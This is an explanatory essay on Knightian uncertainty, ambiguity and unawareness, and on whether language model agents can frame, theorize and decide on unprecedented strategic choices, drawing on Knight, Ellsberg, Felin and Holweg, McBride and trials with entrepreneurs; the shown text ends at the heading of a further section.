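# Can language model agents be trusted with decisions under Knightian uncertainty?

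## Risk, Knightian uncertainty and language model agents

Knightian uncertainty, named after the American economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty to which nobody can attach well-founded probabilities. A company faces it when deciding whether to launch a kind of product nobody has ever sold. The company can count the buyers of somewhat similar products, ask people what they would pay, and work out what a factory would cost. But it can't get the odds of success from this information, because too few earlier launches closely resemble this one.

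Companies can now hand part of such a decision to a language model agent, which uses the same technology as a chatbot but can also take a series of actions, such as searching, running code, buying things or ordering experiments. These agents learn largely from records of the past, and strategy researchers, who study how firms decide what to do, disagree about whether an agent can supply what an unprecedented decision needs.

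### Knight's distinction

Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, set out to explain why profit exists. If everyone could foresee the future, competition would eliminate the gap between a product's cost and its price. Chance alone does not restore this gap. Champagne makers cannot predict which bottles will burst, but a steady share bursts every year, so they treat the loss as a fixed cost, like labour. Fire insurance similarly turns the risk to buildings into a fixed cost by pooling it across many owners. To explain profit, Knight therefore needed a kind of ignorance that pooling could not remove.

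Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty by asking where a probability comes from. Anyone can calculate the chance that a perfect die lands on six without throwing it. The chance that a building burns can't be calculated this way, so an insurer counts past fires. Knight called the third kind of probability an estimate, where there is no valid basis for grouping cases together. In his example, a manufacturer considering a large expansion of the works measures what can be measured, but must finally rely on judgment. There are too few similar expansions to show how often such judgments are right. Knight used "risk" for the first two kinds of probability and "uncertainty" for the third.

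The border is soft, as he admitted. Nothing is wholly unique, and a loose enough idea of similarity will always produce a class of cases. One could work out what share of all past factory extensions succeeded; Knight found it hard to imagine anyone acting on the figure. (Loosely similar cases are what a system trained on the past has in abundance, so a good deal turns on whether he was right about that.)

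Knight also insisted that people facing uncertainty still make "a judgment of probability", along with a further judgment of how far to trust it. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) therefore takes Knight's uncertainty to mean that objective probabilities are missing while personal ones remain. *Chance, probability, and uncertainty at the edge of human reasoning* (Townsend, Hunt and Rady, 2024) attributes a broader view to Knight, in which the future is really undetermined, people know only part of the present, and beliefs fill the gap. On this reading, even the set of possibilities is unknowable. *Knightian Uncertainty in Entrepreneurship Research* (Dorobat, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 238 articles from seven disciplines and found considerable agreement about the concept within disciplines but not across them.

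Some of the confusion comes from using one name for two conditions. Under ambiguity, people know the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. Under unawareness, they have not thought of some of the outcomes, or of some of the actions open to them. The company with the new product faces both. It knows that demand may be high or low, but not how likely each is. It may also not have considered that buyers will use the product for something else, or that a regulator will class it as a medical device. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) collect many names for unawareness, including "unforeseen contingencies" and "unknowledge" in economics, "state space uncertainty" in philosophy, and "bolts from the blue" in management.

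### Ellsberg's urn

Ambiguity is the easier of the two to study, because a single urn is enough to produce it. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes an urn that holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in a proportion the player isn't told. The player chooses between bets I and II, then between bets III and IV, on one ball drawn at random.

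| Bet | Wins $100 on | Chance of winning | Expected value if black and yellow are equal | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | red | 1/3 | $33.33 | $33.33 |
| II | black | 0 to 2/3 | $33.33 | $0 |
| III | red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | $66.67 | $33.33 |
| IV | black or yellow | 2/3 | $66.67 | $66.67 |

Most people choose I over II and IV over III. Each choice seems sensible because it favors the bet with known odds, but no set of probabilities is consistent with both. Let *r*, *b* and *y* be the player's probabilities of red, black and yellow. Preferring I to II means that *r* > *b*. Preferring IV to III means that *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, which simplifies to *b* > *r*. Attitudes to money cannot explain the two choices, because every bet pays either $100 or nothing, and anyone who prefers $100 to nothing should want the larger chance of it.

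The standard rule for decisions under risk is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. To use the rule here, the player must first guess the mix of black and yellow balls. If the guess is thirty black and thirty yellow, both pairs of options tie. If it is twenty black and forty yellow, I has a higher expected value than II ($33.33 against $22.22), but III also has a higher expected value than IV ($77.78 against $66.67). With forty black and twenty yellow, both preferences flip, so no mix gives the usual answers of I over II and IV over III.

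The maxmin rule requires no guess, since it picks the option with the best worst case. Ellsberg pointed out that it can't rank the four bets by their payoffs alone, because each of them can pay nothing. It can rank them if "worst case" means the lowest expected value over all the mixes the urn might contain, a version that the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler formalized in 1989. As the last column of the table shows, this version ranks bet I above II and IV above III, which matches most people's choices. But Machina and Siniscalchi note an odd result. Bets I and III tie at $33.33, although III wins whenever I wins and also wins on yellow. They tie because the worst mix for III has no yellow balls, so the extra way to win adds nothing to its lowest expected value.

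Ellsberg's own proposal was a compromise. Score each bet as

ρ × (expected value on the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (lowest expected value),

where ρ, between 0 and 1, is the player's confidence in the estimate. With ρ at one quarter and an estimate of equal numbers, the four bets score $33.33, $8.33, $41.67 and $66.67. The usual choices survive and III now beats I. If the player draws a few sample balls and ρ rises, the scores move towards plain expected value.

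Ellsberg's rule tends to favour familiar options, whose odds people know or think they know, over innovations. Ellsberg recognised this and counted the results of research and development among the things likely to seem ambiguous. A company that applied the rule to every new product, with low confidence in its estimates, would launch few of them, and the rule gives no way to tell whether that would be prudent or a missed opportunity.

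### Outcomes that nobody listed

Expected value, maxmin and Ellsberg's compromise all start from a complete list of what might happen. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson show what goes wrong without one, using a simplified version of a real case from 1920s Australia. A conservationist wants to get rid of prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She can release a moth that may eat it, or keep digging it up by hand. She lists two possibilities: the moth eats the cactus, or it does not.

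Expected value tells her to weigh the chance that the moth works against the money wasted if it fails. Maxmin keeps her digging, because the worst result of releasing the moth is a thriving cactus plus the wasted money. Neither calculation touches the danger that a modern ecologist would raise early on, that the moth might eat native plants and become a pest itself. It has no column in her table. Other remedies, such as a targeted chemical, have no row. (The real moth did destroy the cactus. Some other imported pest controls in Australia ended badly.)

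She could add a column headed "something else", but calculating expected value would then require a payoff for an outcome that nobody has described, and under maxmin a column that may contain any disaster can give every option the same worst case. Steele and Stefánsson argue that people can still often tell when a situation is likely to bring surprises, even though they cannot say which, and give the example of cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. This suggests that reversible steps are worth more in such situations.

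Unawareness may also explain some ambiguity. *Ambiguity and awareness* presents a formal model in which a person with limited awareness holds several probability distributions at once, rather than the single distribution held by someone aware of everything relevant. The set generally narrows as the person becomes aware of more.

### The subjective Bayesian reply

Many decision theorists would object that the odds are never missing. The philosopher Frank Ramsey argued in 1926 that a degree of belief is how far a person is prepared to act on it, so someone who would accept odds of two to one on an event believes in it to degree one third. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose choices obey a short list of axioms behaves as if they held probabilities and maximised expected utility, which is expected value with money replaced by how much the person values it. On this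 view, a company that launches has revealed what it thinks the odds are, even if it never wrote them down.

Under the sure-thing principle, one of Savage's axioms, an event in which two options pay the same should not affect the choice between them. In the urn example, bets I and II both pay nothing on yellow, and bets III and IV both pay $100 on yellow. Without yellow, the choice between I and II is the same as the choice between III and IV, so a player who takes I and then IV violates the principle. On this view, one should form the best estimate one can, with every doubt already included, and then use it without giving extra weight to the worst case, which would count that case twice.

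Ellsberg replied that how much people trust an estimate is separate from the estimate itself, and that they may reasonably care about that trust when the stakes are high. He had informally asked colleagues about the bets. Some economists, including Paul Samuelson, kept to the axioms. Others, including Savage, broke them and, after thinking it over, decided to keep breaking them. Later experiments confirmed the pattern, including among professional actuaries and insurance underwriters, though Machina and Siniscalchi report that it shrinks considerably when people price each bet separately instead of comparing two side by side.

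Bayesians are right that someone can always be pressed into naming a probability they would bet on, but that number need not be based on anything. Probabilities also divide a fixed total among the listed possibilities. The economist George Shackle disliked this because adding a new possibility means lowering the probabilities of the old ones, even if nothing has happened to make them less believable.

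This matters in practice for language models because a model asked for the probability that a new product will succeed will readily give one, to the decimal place if asked. The figure is useful if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Checking calibration takes many forecasts with known results, and Knight's factory supplies only one. Researchers have begun to test experimentally how models behave when the odds are unknown.

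### How a language model agent works

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Its input is text cut into words and pieces of words, and its output is a probability for every piece that might come next. During training, a computer compares these probabilities with the actual next piece and adjusts the parameters to raise that piece's probability. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right piece, which is about 1.39 for a probability of 25% and 0.69 for 50%. Repeated over trillions of pieces, this training teaches the model much more than grammar, because some text is easier to predict with other skills. For example, a model that can do a calculation can better predict the last line of a worked solution.

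These are probabilities of words, however. If a model puts 70% on "succeeded" after "the launch", that number reflects something about how people write about launches. Using it to estimate the chance that a particular launch will succeed requires a further inference, which may or may not be sound.

Developers then add reinforcement learning on scored tasks. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt (for example, by checking whether code passes its tests or a proof is valid), and training makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. Because the model learns from its own attempts, it can pick up methods that work without a person first writing them down. This training depends on the scores, which are much harder to get for a product launch than for code. A test suite returns thousands of results an hour, while a launch gives one, perhaps three years later,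 that also reflects luck and what competitors did in the meantime.

An agent is a language model run in a loop. The model writes a command, such as a search query or a piece of code. Ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Search gives the model facts from after its training ended. Experiments can also create data that did not exist before. An agent working for the company with the new product could put up a page that takes advance orders, show different prices to different visitors, and count how many pay.

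### Observing and intervening

That last ability matters because a pattern in past data can mislead anyone who acts on it. Knight described deliberate action as requiring a "twofold inference" about what would happen if we did nothing and what our action would change. We cannot infer the second from records of what happened alone.

Free trials can appear to help product launches even when they have no effect, because companies with good products are more willing to let people try them. Suppose that 200 companies launched new products and 100 of them offered free trials. Of the companies offering trials, 80 had strong products, compared with 20 of the others. If strong products succeed 80% of the time and weak ones 30%, with or without a trial, then 70 of the launches with trials would have succeeded, compared with 40 of those without. If a coin flip had decided which companies offered trials,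 each group would have had about 50 strong products, and about 55% of the launches in each would have succeeded.

Statisticians write P(success | trial) for the success rate among companies observed to offer trials, and P(success | do(trial)) for the rate if companies were made to offer them, whatever their product is like. Someone deciding whether to offer a trial needs the second, and the surest way to estimate it is to intervene.

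Language models have more than the first kind of evidence, since their training text includes reports of many experiments. But for a product nobody has sold, the relevant experiment may not exist yet, so somebody has to think of it and run it. A theory, meaning a causal account of how an action would bring about a result, helps them think of it. An experimenter can work out what to vary and what to measure from the theory that "people will pay for this because it saves them a weekly trip", but not from the generalization that "products like this tend to sell".

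Experiments can reduce both ambiguity and unawareness, but in different ways. A player who repeatedly draws a ball from Ellsberg's urn and puts it back gradually learns more about the mix of black and yellow. A draw might also produce a green ball, which nobody had mentioned. A player who looks at the ball will notice this, but an automated tally with columns only for red, black and yellow may count it as yellow.

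### Four jobs in one decision

"Trusting an agent with a decision" can mean several things, and an agent may be fit for some of them and not for others.

Somebody has to frame the problem by saying what the company is trying to achieve, which options it has and which outcomes count. The conservationist made her mistake at this stage, before she had compared anything. Somebody also has to propose a theory of why an option would work, and somebody has to choose by ranking the options on the evidence. Expected value and maxmin address only this ranking. Finally, somebody has to commit resources, which means signing the contracts, spending the money and bearing the loss if the product fails.

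Knight similarly distinguished people's abilities to foresee events, plan for them and carry out a plan. He thought that each varies from person to person, and that a person's confidence is largely independent of how good their judgment is. Nothing suggests that a machine with one of these abilities must have the others. An agent that ranks ten advertisements well has shown that it can choose among the options it was given, but not that it can tell whether advertising was the problem.

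Delegation, meaning giving an agent the right to recommend, choose or carry out a decision within stated limits, can follow the same pattern. A company might let an agent propose theories freely and test them on a budget of a few thousand dollars, while its directors decide whether to build the factory. This assumes that the agent can produce theories worth testing, but some strategy researchers deny that a system trained to predict from past data can do so.

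## The case that prediction from past data cannot yield new theories

Business school researchers Felin and Holweg (2024) argue in *Theory Is All You Need* that a language model imitates the past, while people can reason about causes and so produce knowledge that no existing data contain. Their argument has six premises.

1. A language model learns from text that people have already written, by getting better at predicting the next word.
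2. Its answers therefore follow whatever is common in that text, and it has no separate way of finding out whether a common claim is true.
3. New knowledge often begins with a belief that the existing data do not support, or even contradict.
4. People turn such a belief into knowledge by working out a causal theory, which tells them what to test. The tests then produce data that did not exist before.
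5. Nothing in a language model can form such beliefs or theories.
6. The most valuable decisions in strategy depend on new theories.

They conclude that language models cannot produce new knowledge, lucky accidents aside, and that firms should not hand these decisions to them.

Felin and Holweg coined the term "data–belief asymmetry" for holding a belief that existing data contradict or do not support, and then looking for data to support it. Psychologists usually treat this as a fault and call it confirmation bias or motivated reasoning. Felin and Holweg think many discoveries also start this way.

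Engineers developed the design behind today's language models to translate between languages, and Felin and Holweg see the result as a general translator that restates the same thing in different words. This gives a model "Wikipedia-level" knowledge of almost everything, but a specialist rarely learns anything new about her own field from an encyclopedia.

They contrast this with how children learn to talk. A child hears about 20,000 words a day, or 36.5 million by the age of five. The largest models of early 2024 trained on about 13 trillion, which a child would need 1.8 million years to hear. Yet children soon produce sentences that nobody has said to them, so they conclude that the mind must add something to its data. The comparison shows that children learn from far fewer examples. It's weaker evidence about what a trained model can do, since a model that needs more examples to learn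 may still produce ideas that weren't in them.

Felin and Holweg also say they are describing AI as it was when they wrote, and that later systems might reproduce the abilities they consider human. But they call the limits "structural", and a structural limit should persist in later models. Whether their argument applies to those models depends on which of its premises describe something permanent.

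### The theory-based view

The premise about strategy comes from the theory-based view, a school of strategy research which holds that firms create value by forming and testing their own causal theories. Its reasoning resembles Knight's account of profit. If every developer in a city can buy the same accurate forecast that a disused dockyard will become valuable, they will bid up the price of the land until no profit is left. A developer can then make money only by having a use for the dockyard that the others have not thought of or do not believe in.

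Even if a model predicts well, Felin and Holweg expect that firms that all consult it will reach much the same conclusions and that none will gain an advantage over the others. They suggest that each firm train or adapt its tools to its own theory and data.

This argument is about beating rivals, and it does not apply to research. A new drug works just as well if ten laboratories could have found it with the same software. For research decisions, Felin and Holweg need the stronger claim that the software could not have found the drug at all.

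### Birds, weights and the Wright brothers

Their main example is powered flight. By the late nineteenth century, people had been trying and failing to fly for centuries, and some eminent scientists thought they knew why. In 1888 Joseph LeConte, later president of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, compared birds by weight and found that none above about 50 pounds could fly. Ostriches and emus could not fly at all, and turkeys and bustards took off with difficulty. A flying machine that could carry a person would weigh far more than 50 pounds, so LeConte judged it "impossible, in spite of the testimony of birds".

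In 1901 Simon Newcomb, a leading astronomer and mathematician, observed that most fliers are small insects and that the largest, the condor, reportedly struggles to take off after a big meal. He also argued that no combination of known materials would make human flight possible. The physicist Lord Kelvin declined to join the Aeronautical Society because he had "not the slightest molecule of faith in aerial navigation". In 1896 the German pioneer Otto Lilienthal died after a crash. In 1903 a machine built by the scientist Samuel Langley failed in front of a crowd, and the *New York Times* guessed that human flight was one to ten million years away. The Wright brothers flew nine weeks after Langley's failure.

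Felin and Holweg write that "no rational Bayesian should have believed in heavier-than-air flight". They use "rational Bayesian" to mean someone who matches beliefs to evidence and gives weight to experts. Wilbur Wright knew how he looked to others, and in a letter he described himself as "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible".

The Wright brothers asked what a flying machine would have to do, rather than arguing with LeConte about whether the evidence favoured flight. They divided the answer into the problems of lift, propulsion and steering. LeConte had recorded how much birds weigh, but the Wrights watched how birds hold their wings when they bank and turn.

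A little physics shows why the second kind of fact was more useful. The lift on a wing is

½ × ρ × v² × S × C,

where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, S the area of the wing and C a number that depends on its shape and its angle to the wind. If every dimension of a bird doubles, its weight grows eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so it must fly about 1.4 times as fast to stay up. This is a good reason for large birds to struggle, because muscles have to supply the extra power. It also tells an engineer what to change. LeConte's pattern was real, but it described animals that can't fit an engine or try another wing.

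The Wrights began their work on lift by asking the Smithsonian Institution for records of earlier attempts and studying Lilienthal's measurements, some of which turned out to overstate lift. They then built a wind tunnel and measured small wings of many shapes at many angles. These tests were inexpensive and safe. They were also more informative than a crash, which would show that something was wrong with the machine but often not what. The Wrights chose their flying site just as deliberately. They asked the US Weather Bureau for somewhere with steady wind, open space, soft ground and privacy, which led them to Kitty Hawk, North Carolina.

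The Wrights' success may have depended less on believing against the evidence than this account suggests. Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School points out that they built on 30 years of aviation research and failure. His reply appears in *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from a debate among strategy researchers. Lilienthal had glided successfully many times before the crash that killed him. There was evidence on both sides, and the Wrights knew the favourable part better than Kelvin did.

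LeConte's mistake also looks more like a bad choice of comparison than excessive respect for data. He put flying machines in the same class as birds, the kind of loose grouping that Knight distrusted. Someone who matched her beliefs to the evidence could have given the bird figures little weight because machines differ from birds in the respects that matter. Felin and Holweg's answer is that the data did not show her which respects those were, and they quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi: "things are not labeled evidence in nature".

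They admit two other weaknesses. They "opportunistically selected" a case in which the unpopular belief was right, and it is hard to distinguish in advance between a delusion and a belief that is ahead of its time. These weaknesses limit what anyone can learn from the Wrights about how to decide. Inventors of perpetual motion machines also ignored the experts, and they lost their money. To know whether such stubbornness is worthwhile, one would have to count everyone who showed it, including the failures, most of whom have been forgotten.

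### A language model in 1633

The second example is a hypothetical language model trained in 1633, the year of Galileo's trial, on everything written so far and asked whether the Earth goes round the Sun. Most of the text would have put the Earth at the centre, including the works of Aristotle and Ptolemy and the popular textbooks that repeated them. Ptolemy's calculations also predicted the positions of the planets well. Copernicus had published the opposite view in 1543, but it remained on the fringe and the Church had suppressed his book. Felin and Holweg argue that the model would have classed Galileo's view as delusional. It would have rated astrology more favourably, which the astronomer Tycho Brahe had defended in print.

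This argument is partly right. A hundred textbooks that copy Ptolemy provide about as much evidence as one, and a careful reader weighs them accordingly. But training a model to predict text rewards it for repeating Ptolemy's claims about as often as the books do.

But the example concerns what the model would output if asked for the truth, not what it could work out. A language model's probabilities depend on the text that comes before. After the opening pages of a treatise by Copernicus, the most likely continuation is more of his argument, so the same model could have argued Galileo's case on request. *A Review of “Theory Is All You Need” by Felin and Holwig*, a blog post from April 2024, describes a test of this on a real model. Its writer asked Claude 3 Sonnet whether an ordinary table is conscious, and the answer was a plain no. When he told it to answer as a creative scientist who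 develops theories to justify unexpected phenomena, it suggested that consciousness might arise from the interactions of the table's particles. So a model can produce beliefs that go beyond the evidence, but such beliefs are easy to generate and most are no more promising than this one.

The comparison with Galileo is unfair in another way. Most scholars of 1633 would have failed the same test. Galileo had done something they had not, which was to point a telescope at Jupiter and Venus and see moons and phases that the old system did not lead anyone to expect. A model that can only read has no telescope, but an agent that can order observations is in a different position. (Researchers have since trained historical-cutoff models, whose text stops at a chosen date, so the example need not stay imaginary.)

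The second premise, that a model cannot check a common claim, is the most vulnerable to changes in technology because it describes a model that has learned only to predict text. Reinforcement learning favours reasoning that worked, even if people had rarely written it, and agents can run experiments. Neither guarantees a good new idea, but both give the model evidence that does not depend on how often people have repeated a claim.

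### Averages and recombination

Felin restates the case more sharply in his essay for Chatterji and colleagues. He argues that AI cannot do strategy because it looks backward, learns about populations and recombines old patterns by correlation. He uses the 1633 example to support the first point.

Training adjusts a model to do well on average over a huge number of cases. Suppose that cutting prices earns each of 90 ordinary firms an extra $10 million and costs each of 10 luxury brands $30 million. The average effect is a gain of $6 million, but a luxury brand that cut prices on that basis would lose $30 million. A model can easily avoid this error, because luxury brands are common enough for it to learn that they differ. Felin is worried about features that occur only once. He cites the psychologist Gordon Allport, who argued in 1961 that statistics cannot measure what is unique to one person,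 because measuring requires variation across many people. A firm with a theory nobody else holds is in the same position. Felin adds that disagreement among judges may be a sign of value, and that averaging their judgments would remove this sign. He cites studies by Bonelli and Gius of how people pick start-ups.

People, like models, have no statistics on an unprecedented plan. A founder with such a plan has to break it into parts that are less unusual, as the Wrights did when they tested wings separately from engines. Felin's objection holds when someone asks a model for the success rate of plans like hers, but it is weaker when someone asks the model to help with the parts.

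Felin's point about recombination is harder to answer. Many people think of invention as combining existing things. Choosing five ingredients from a list of 1,000 gives about 8 trillion combinations, nearly all of them useless, so an inventor needs some way to pick out the few worth trying. Felin says that a theory makes these stand out to people, and may also suggest ingredients that were not on the list. A language model has more things to combine than any person could remember, but he argues that it picks combinations according to what has gone together in the past, which gives no reason to expect that a new one will create value.

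He is right that combining things does not explain invention. His claim that past associations are a poor guide is an empirical one, though, and his essay offers no measurements to support it. A chemist's sense of which reactions are worth trying also comes from past reactions, and it is much better than picking at random.

### Why rare ideas are hard to reach

McBride (2026), in *Mean Articulation Machines*, gives a more mechanical account of the same limit. McBride argues that models' design makes them very good at expressing what people have typically written about a subject, but also keeps them from straying far from it. The "mean" in the title is loose, since models do not literally output an average.

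During training, common patterns shape a language model's parameters more than rare ones. When the model writes, common patterns are favored again, because the software that picks each next word usually discards the least likely options. One popular setting keeps only the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to, say, 95%. A continuation with a probability of one in a thousand may therefore never appear, however good it is.

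McBride supports this with experiments that McCoy and colleagues reported in 2023. They asked models to decode messages in which every letter had been shifted along the alphabet. The models could undo a shift of 13 places, which is a common puzzle on the internet, but failed with shifts of 2 or 8, although the rule is the same. The models also recalled the birthdays of very famous people 99% of the time, but those of obscure people only about 23%.

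McBride uses such results to rank tasks by difficulty. Summaries, standard frameworks and simple combinations are easy. Guessing explanations, reasoning about causes and forming new strategies are harder. The hardest are decisions under Knightian uncertainty, long-range plans and ideas that contradict many accepted facts at once. For instance, an agent helping to decide whether to enter an unfamiliar market would describe documented cases of similar markets, but McBride thinks it would not supply the speculative causal explanation the decision needs.

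Einstein's theory of relativity and Apple's iPhone are two famous successes at the hard end of the scale. Before 2007, most of the industry agreed that a phone needed physical keys or a stylus, a removable battery, a light operating system, a plastic screen and, if it was expensive, a fast 3G connection. The first iPhone had none of these. McBride argues that a model asked in 2006 for an innovative phone would have described an improved BlackBerry.

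If each of those choices had a one in ten chance of appearing in a proposal, independently of the others, all five would appear together once in 100,000 proposals. But the choices were connected. Someone who thinks of a phone as a small computer with a large screen has a reason to drop the keys and to want a better operating system. Suppose that one proposal in a hundred starts from that idea, and that each of the five choices then has a 60% chance of appearing. All five would then appear together about once in 1,300 proposals (0.01 × 0.6⁵), nearly 80 times as often. These figures are invented, but the mechanism is real and applies to language models, because the words a model has already written change the probabilities of the next ones. A model may therefore be much more likely to propose an unusual combination once it has written down the theory behind it.

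Not all of Apple's decisions were leaps of imagination, either. By McBride's own account, the company made a prototype with a keyboard in case the touchscreen failed. Steve Jobs demanded glass after a plastic screen got scratched in his pocket, an accidental experiment that produced new data.

McBride considers telling a model to reject whatever most people believe, but objects that nobody knows in advance which beliefs to reject, or how. That seems correct, and it means the difficulty lies in choosing among unusual ideas rather than producing them.

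The shift-cipher results come from 2023 models, and McBride's other comparisons, in which models are typically 20% to 30% behind people on reasoning tests, include no models later than 2025. Scores like these go out of date within months. McBride also grants that models had reached gold-medal level on problems like those in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which is hard to explain by frequency alone. The paper's strongest claim, that current designs will never make a breakthrough, is an inference from how models work. As McBride acknowledges, no benchmark measures the ability to produce a true idea that contradicts several accepted facts, or to judge well under radical uncertainty.

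### Can a doubter experiment?

Felin and Holweg argue that people start experiments because they hold beliefs that go beyond the data. A Bayesian can reply that even someone who doubts a theory has reason to test it if the test takes few resources and the possible gain is large.

An investor in 1900 might think a flying machine design has a 1% chance of working. Building the machine would cost $500, and a working one would bring in $10,000. If she built it at once, her expected return would be 0.01 × $10,000 − $500, a loss of $400.

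She could first test a model of the wing for $10. The test gives a good result for 90% of workable designs and, by mistake, for 5% of unworkable ones. The chance of a good result is then

0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0585.

After a good result, her belief should rise to 0.009 ÷ 0.0585, or about 15%. Building then has an expected gain of 0.154 × $10,000 − $500, or about $1,038. A good result comes 5.85% of the time, so the option to build is worth about $61, which leaves her about $51 ahead on average after paying for the test. She is therefore right to pay for it, even though she thinks the machine will almost certainly fail.

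| Belief that the design works | Belief after a good result | Build at once | Test first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8% | −$490 | −$10 | do neither |
| 1% | 15% | −$400 | +$51 | test |
| 20% | 82% | +$1,500 | +$1,680 | test |
| 60% | 96% | +$5,500 | +$5,110 | build at once |

Testing is the best choice for any belief between about 0.4% and 33%. This helps under Knightian uncertainty because the investor only needs to be fairly sure that her probability lies in this wide range, even if she has no good basis for a particular figure. A stronger belief is a reason to skip the test. With these numbers, someone who put a 60% probability on Wilbur Wright's belief that human flight was possible should have started building without testing first.

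Felin and Holweg, like Ramsey, measure the strength of a belief by how ready a person is to act on it. By that measure, someone who pays for a wind tunnel has shown only that she puts the chance of success above some small number. If Kelvin had no faith at all in the idea, he gave it a probability of zero, and no test would have been worth paying for in his view. A Bayesian must therefore give an idea some chance of being right to justify testing it, but she doesn't have to believe it against the evidence.

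Several tests can also replace one great leap of faith. If the investor can repeat the $10 test after a good result, and the two tests do not share errors, a second good result raises her belief from 15% to 77%. Her average gain from the whole procedure rises to about $65.

### Somebody has to think of the test

This reply assumes that there is a design, that someone has thought of a test for it, and that the test's error rates are known. Felin and Holweg say that models of belief updating explain how to use new data but not where the data come from or which data are relevant. Calculations from LeConte's bird weights could not have produced the idea of a wind tunnel. The investor was unaware of the tunnel until someone proposed it, and nobody can calculate the expected value of an option that hasn't been listed.

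With the same numbers, the value of a test depends on how likely the proposed design is to work. Suppose designs picked more or less at random have a 0.1% chance of working. A good test result then raises the investor's estimate of that chance to only 1.8%, below the 5% at which building pays. The test cannot change her decision, so the money she spends on it is wasted. If a theory of flight lets her propose designs with a 1% chance instead, each test becomes worth about $51. The theory only has to raise the share of good designs among those she tries. It can do this without contradicting the evidence or being right most of the time.

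Much cheaper tests can partly make up for poor proposals. If a test costs $1 and she can repeat it on designs that pass, even the 0.1% designs are worth about $5 each on average. A machine that generates thousands of ideas could make money this way without much of a theory, if somebody can supply a cheap, reasonably accurate test. A wind tunnel is such a test for wings. For a product that nobody has sold, the closest equivalent is a page that takes advance orders, but it may not reveal why customers give up on the product a year later.

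The Bayesian reply defeats the strong form of the third premise, because testing an idea doesn't require believing it. It leaves open whether a language model can propose designs and tests good enough to be worth the money. Felin and Holweg's examples can't settle that question, because none of them involves a language model agent.

### Teaching founders to test their theories

The theory-based view has experimental evidence from trials with entrepreneurs. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combined four randomised trials involving 759 firms. Camuffo's team had first published one of these, a trial of 116 Italian start-ups, in 2020. According to Spina, one of the investigators, both groups in that trial attended ten training sessions, and the researchers then collected information at 16 points over about a year.

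Instructors taught both groups the same tools, including customer interviews, surveys and the business model canvas, a one-page chart of how a firm makes money. Founders in the treatment group also had to write down a theory of why their business would create value, derive hypotheses from it and design tests that could prove them wrong. One founder in London, who sold consumer electronics, had a theory that customers don't care about technology and only want their problem solved. He tested it by advertising some memory cards as solutions for particular devices and others as products. The cards advertised as solutions sold much better, and memory cards grew to a third of his business.

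The table shows the estimated effects of the extra training. A radical change of course means a major change in what the firm offers or whom it sells to.

| Trial | Firms | Share closing the project | Radical changes of course per firm | Revenue per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, 2016 | 116 | +3.5 points | +0.26 | +€10,799 |
| Milan, 2017 | 250 | +9.6 points | +0.01 | +€1,517 |
| Turin, 2018 | 132 | +15.8 points | −0.47 | +€3,254 |
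| London, 2019 | 261 | +9.7 points | −0.04 | +€12,228 |
| All four | 759 | +9.8 points | −0.05 | +€6,999 |

The clearest effect of the training was that founders abandoned their projects more often. About a third of all firms did so during the study, and the training raised the chance by nearly ten percentage points. Camuffo and colleagues count this as a benefit because it frees people from ideas that would fail. That is plausible, but nobody can observe what the abandoned projects would have earned.

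The evidence on how training affects changes of course is less clear. The first trial found that trained founders changed course more often, but the later trials did not replicate this. Across all four trials, training made firms 8.3 percentage points more likely to change course exactly once and 3.7 points less likely to do so more than twice. Camuffo and colleagues interpret this as more focused searching. *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, an earlier version of the same study, had summarized the result as fewer changes, so this interpretation came after the data.

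The revenue gap is positive in all four trials. If the training had no effect, a combined gap that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. But many firms earned nothing and one added almost €1.5 million, so a few successes can change the average a lot. Only the Turin result is statistically significant on its own by the usual standard.

The results of other trials are more complicated. Novelli and Spina (2024), in *Making business model decisions like scientists*, gave entrepreneurs similar training in an experiment with 261 participants. The effect on performance varied with how far a firm had already settled its business model. The London trial also had 261 firms, so the two papers may describe the same people. Felin and Holweg also cite a 2023 paper by Agarwal and colleagues, who ran a trial with entrepreneurs in Tanzania. Bocconi University describes a further trial, by Gambardella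 and Messinese, in which 308 Italian founders learned to think like scientists, to think like designers, or neither. Those who learned to think like designers tended to persist through obstacles, while those who learned to think like scientists gave up sooner but had higher average revenue.

These trials give fairly good evidence that people can learn to state and test theories, and that doing so changes what they decide. But they support only part of Felin and Holweg's argument. Camuffo and colleagues think the training works partly through "methodic doubt," in which founders become more aware of what could go wrong and demand better evidence before they commit. They even describe the process as Bayesian updating. The trained founders did better on average, and they were readier to drop a belief that the evidence did not support, which is close to the opposite of Wilbur Wright's affliction.

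The trials also don't show that a machine could not do the same. All the participants were people, so the results only compare people who had learned a method with people who had not. Instructors could teach the method in a short course, which suggests that much of it can be put into written instructions that an agent could also follow. But the agent could follow them poorly, filling in the boxes marked "theory" and "hypothesis" with fluent text that leads to no useful test.

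Founders also entered the trials with a business idea and a problem they had already chosen, and the training helped them examine it. The trials therefore did not measure how founders came up with their ideas, which is the step Felin and Holweg care about most. To find out whether a machine can do that step, researchers would have to give people and agents the same starting information, let both propose theories and tests, and see whose proposals held up.

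## The case that foresight can be computed when decisions can be scored

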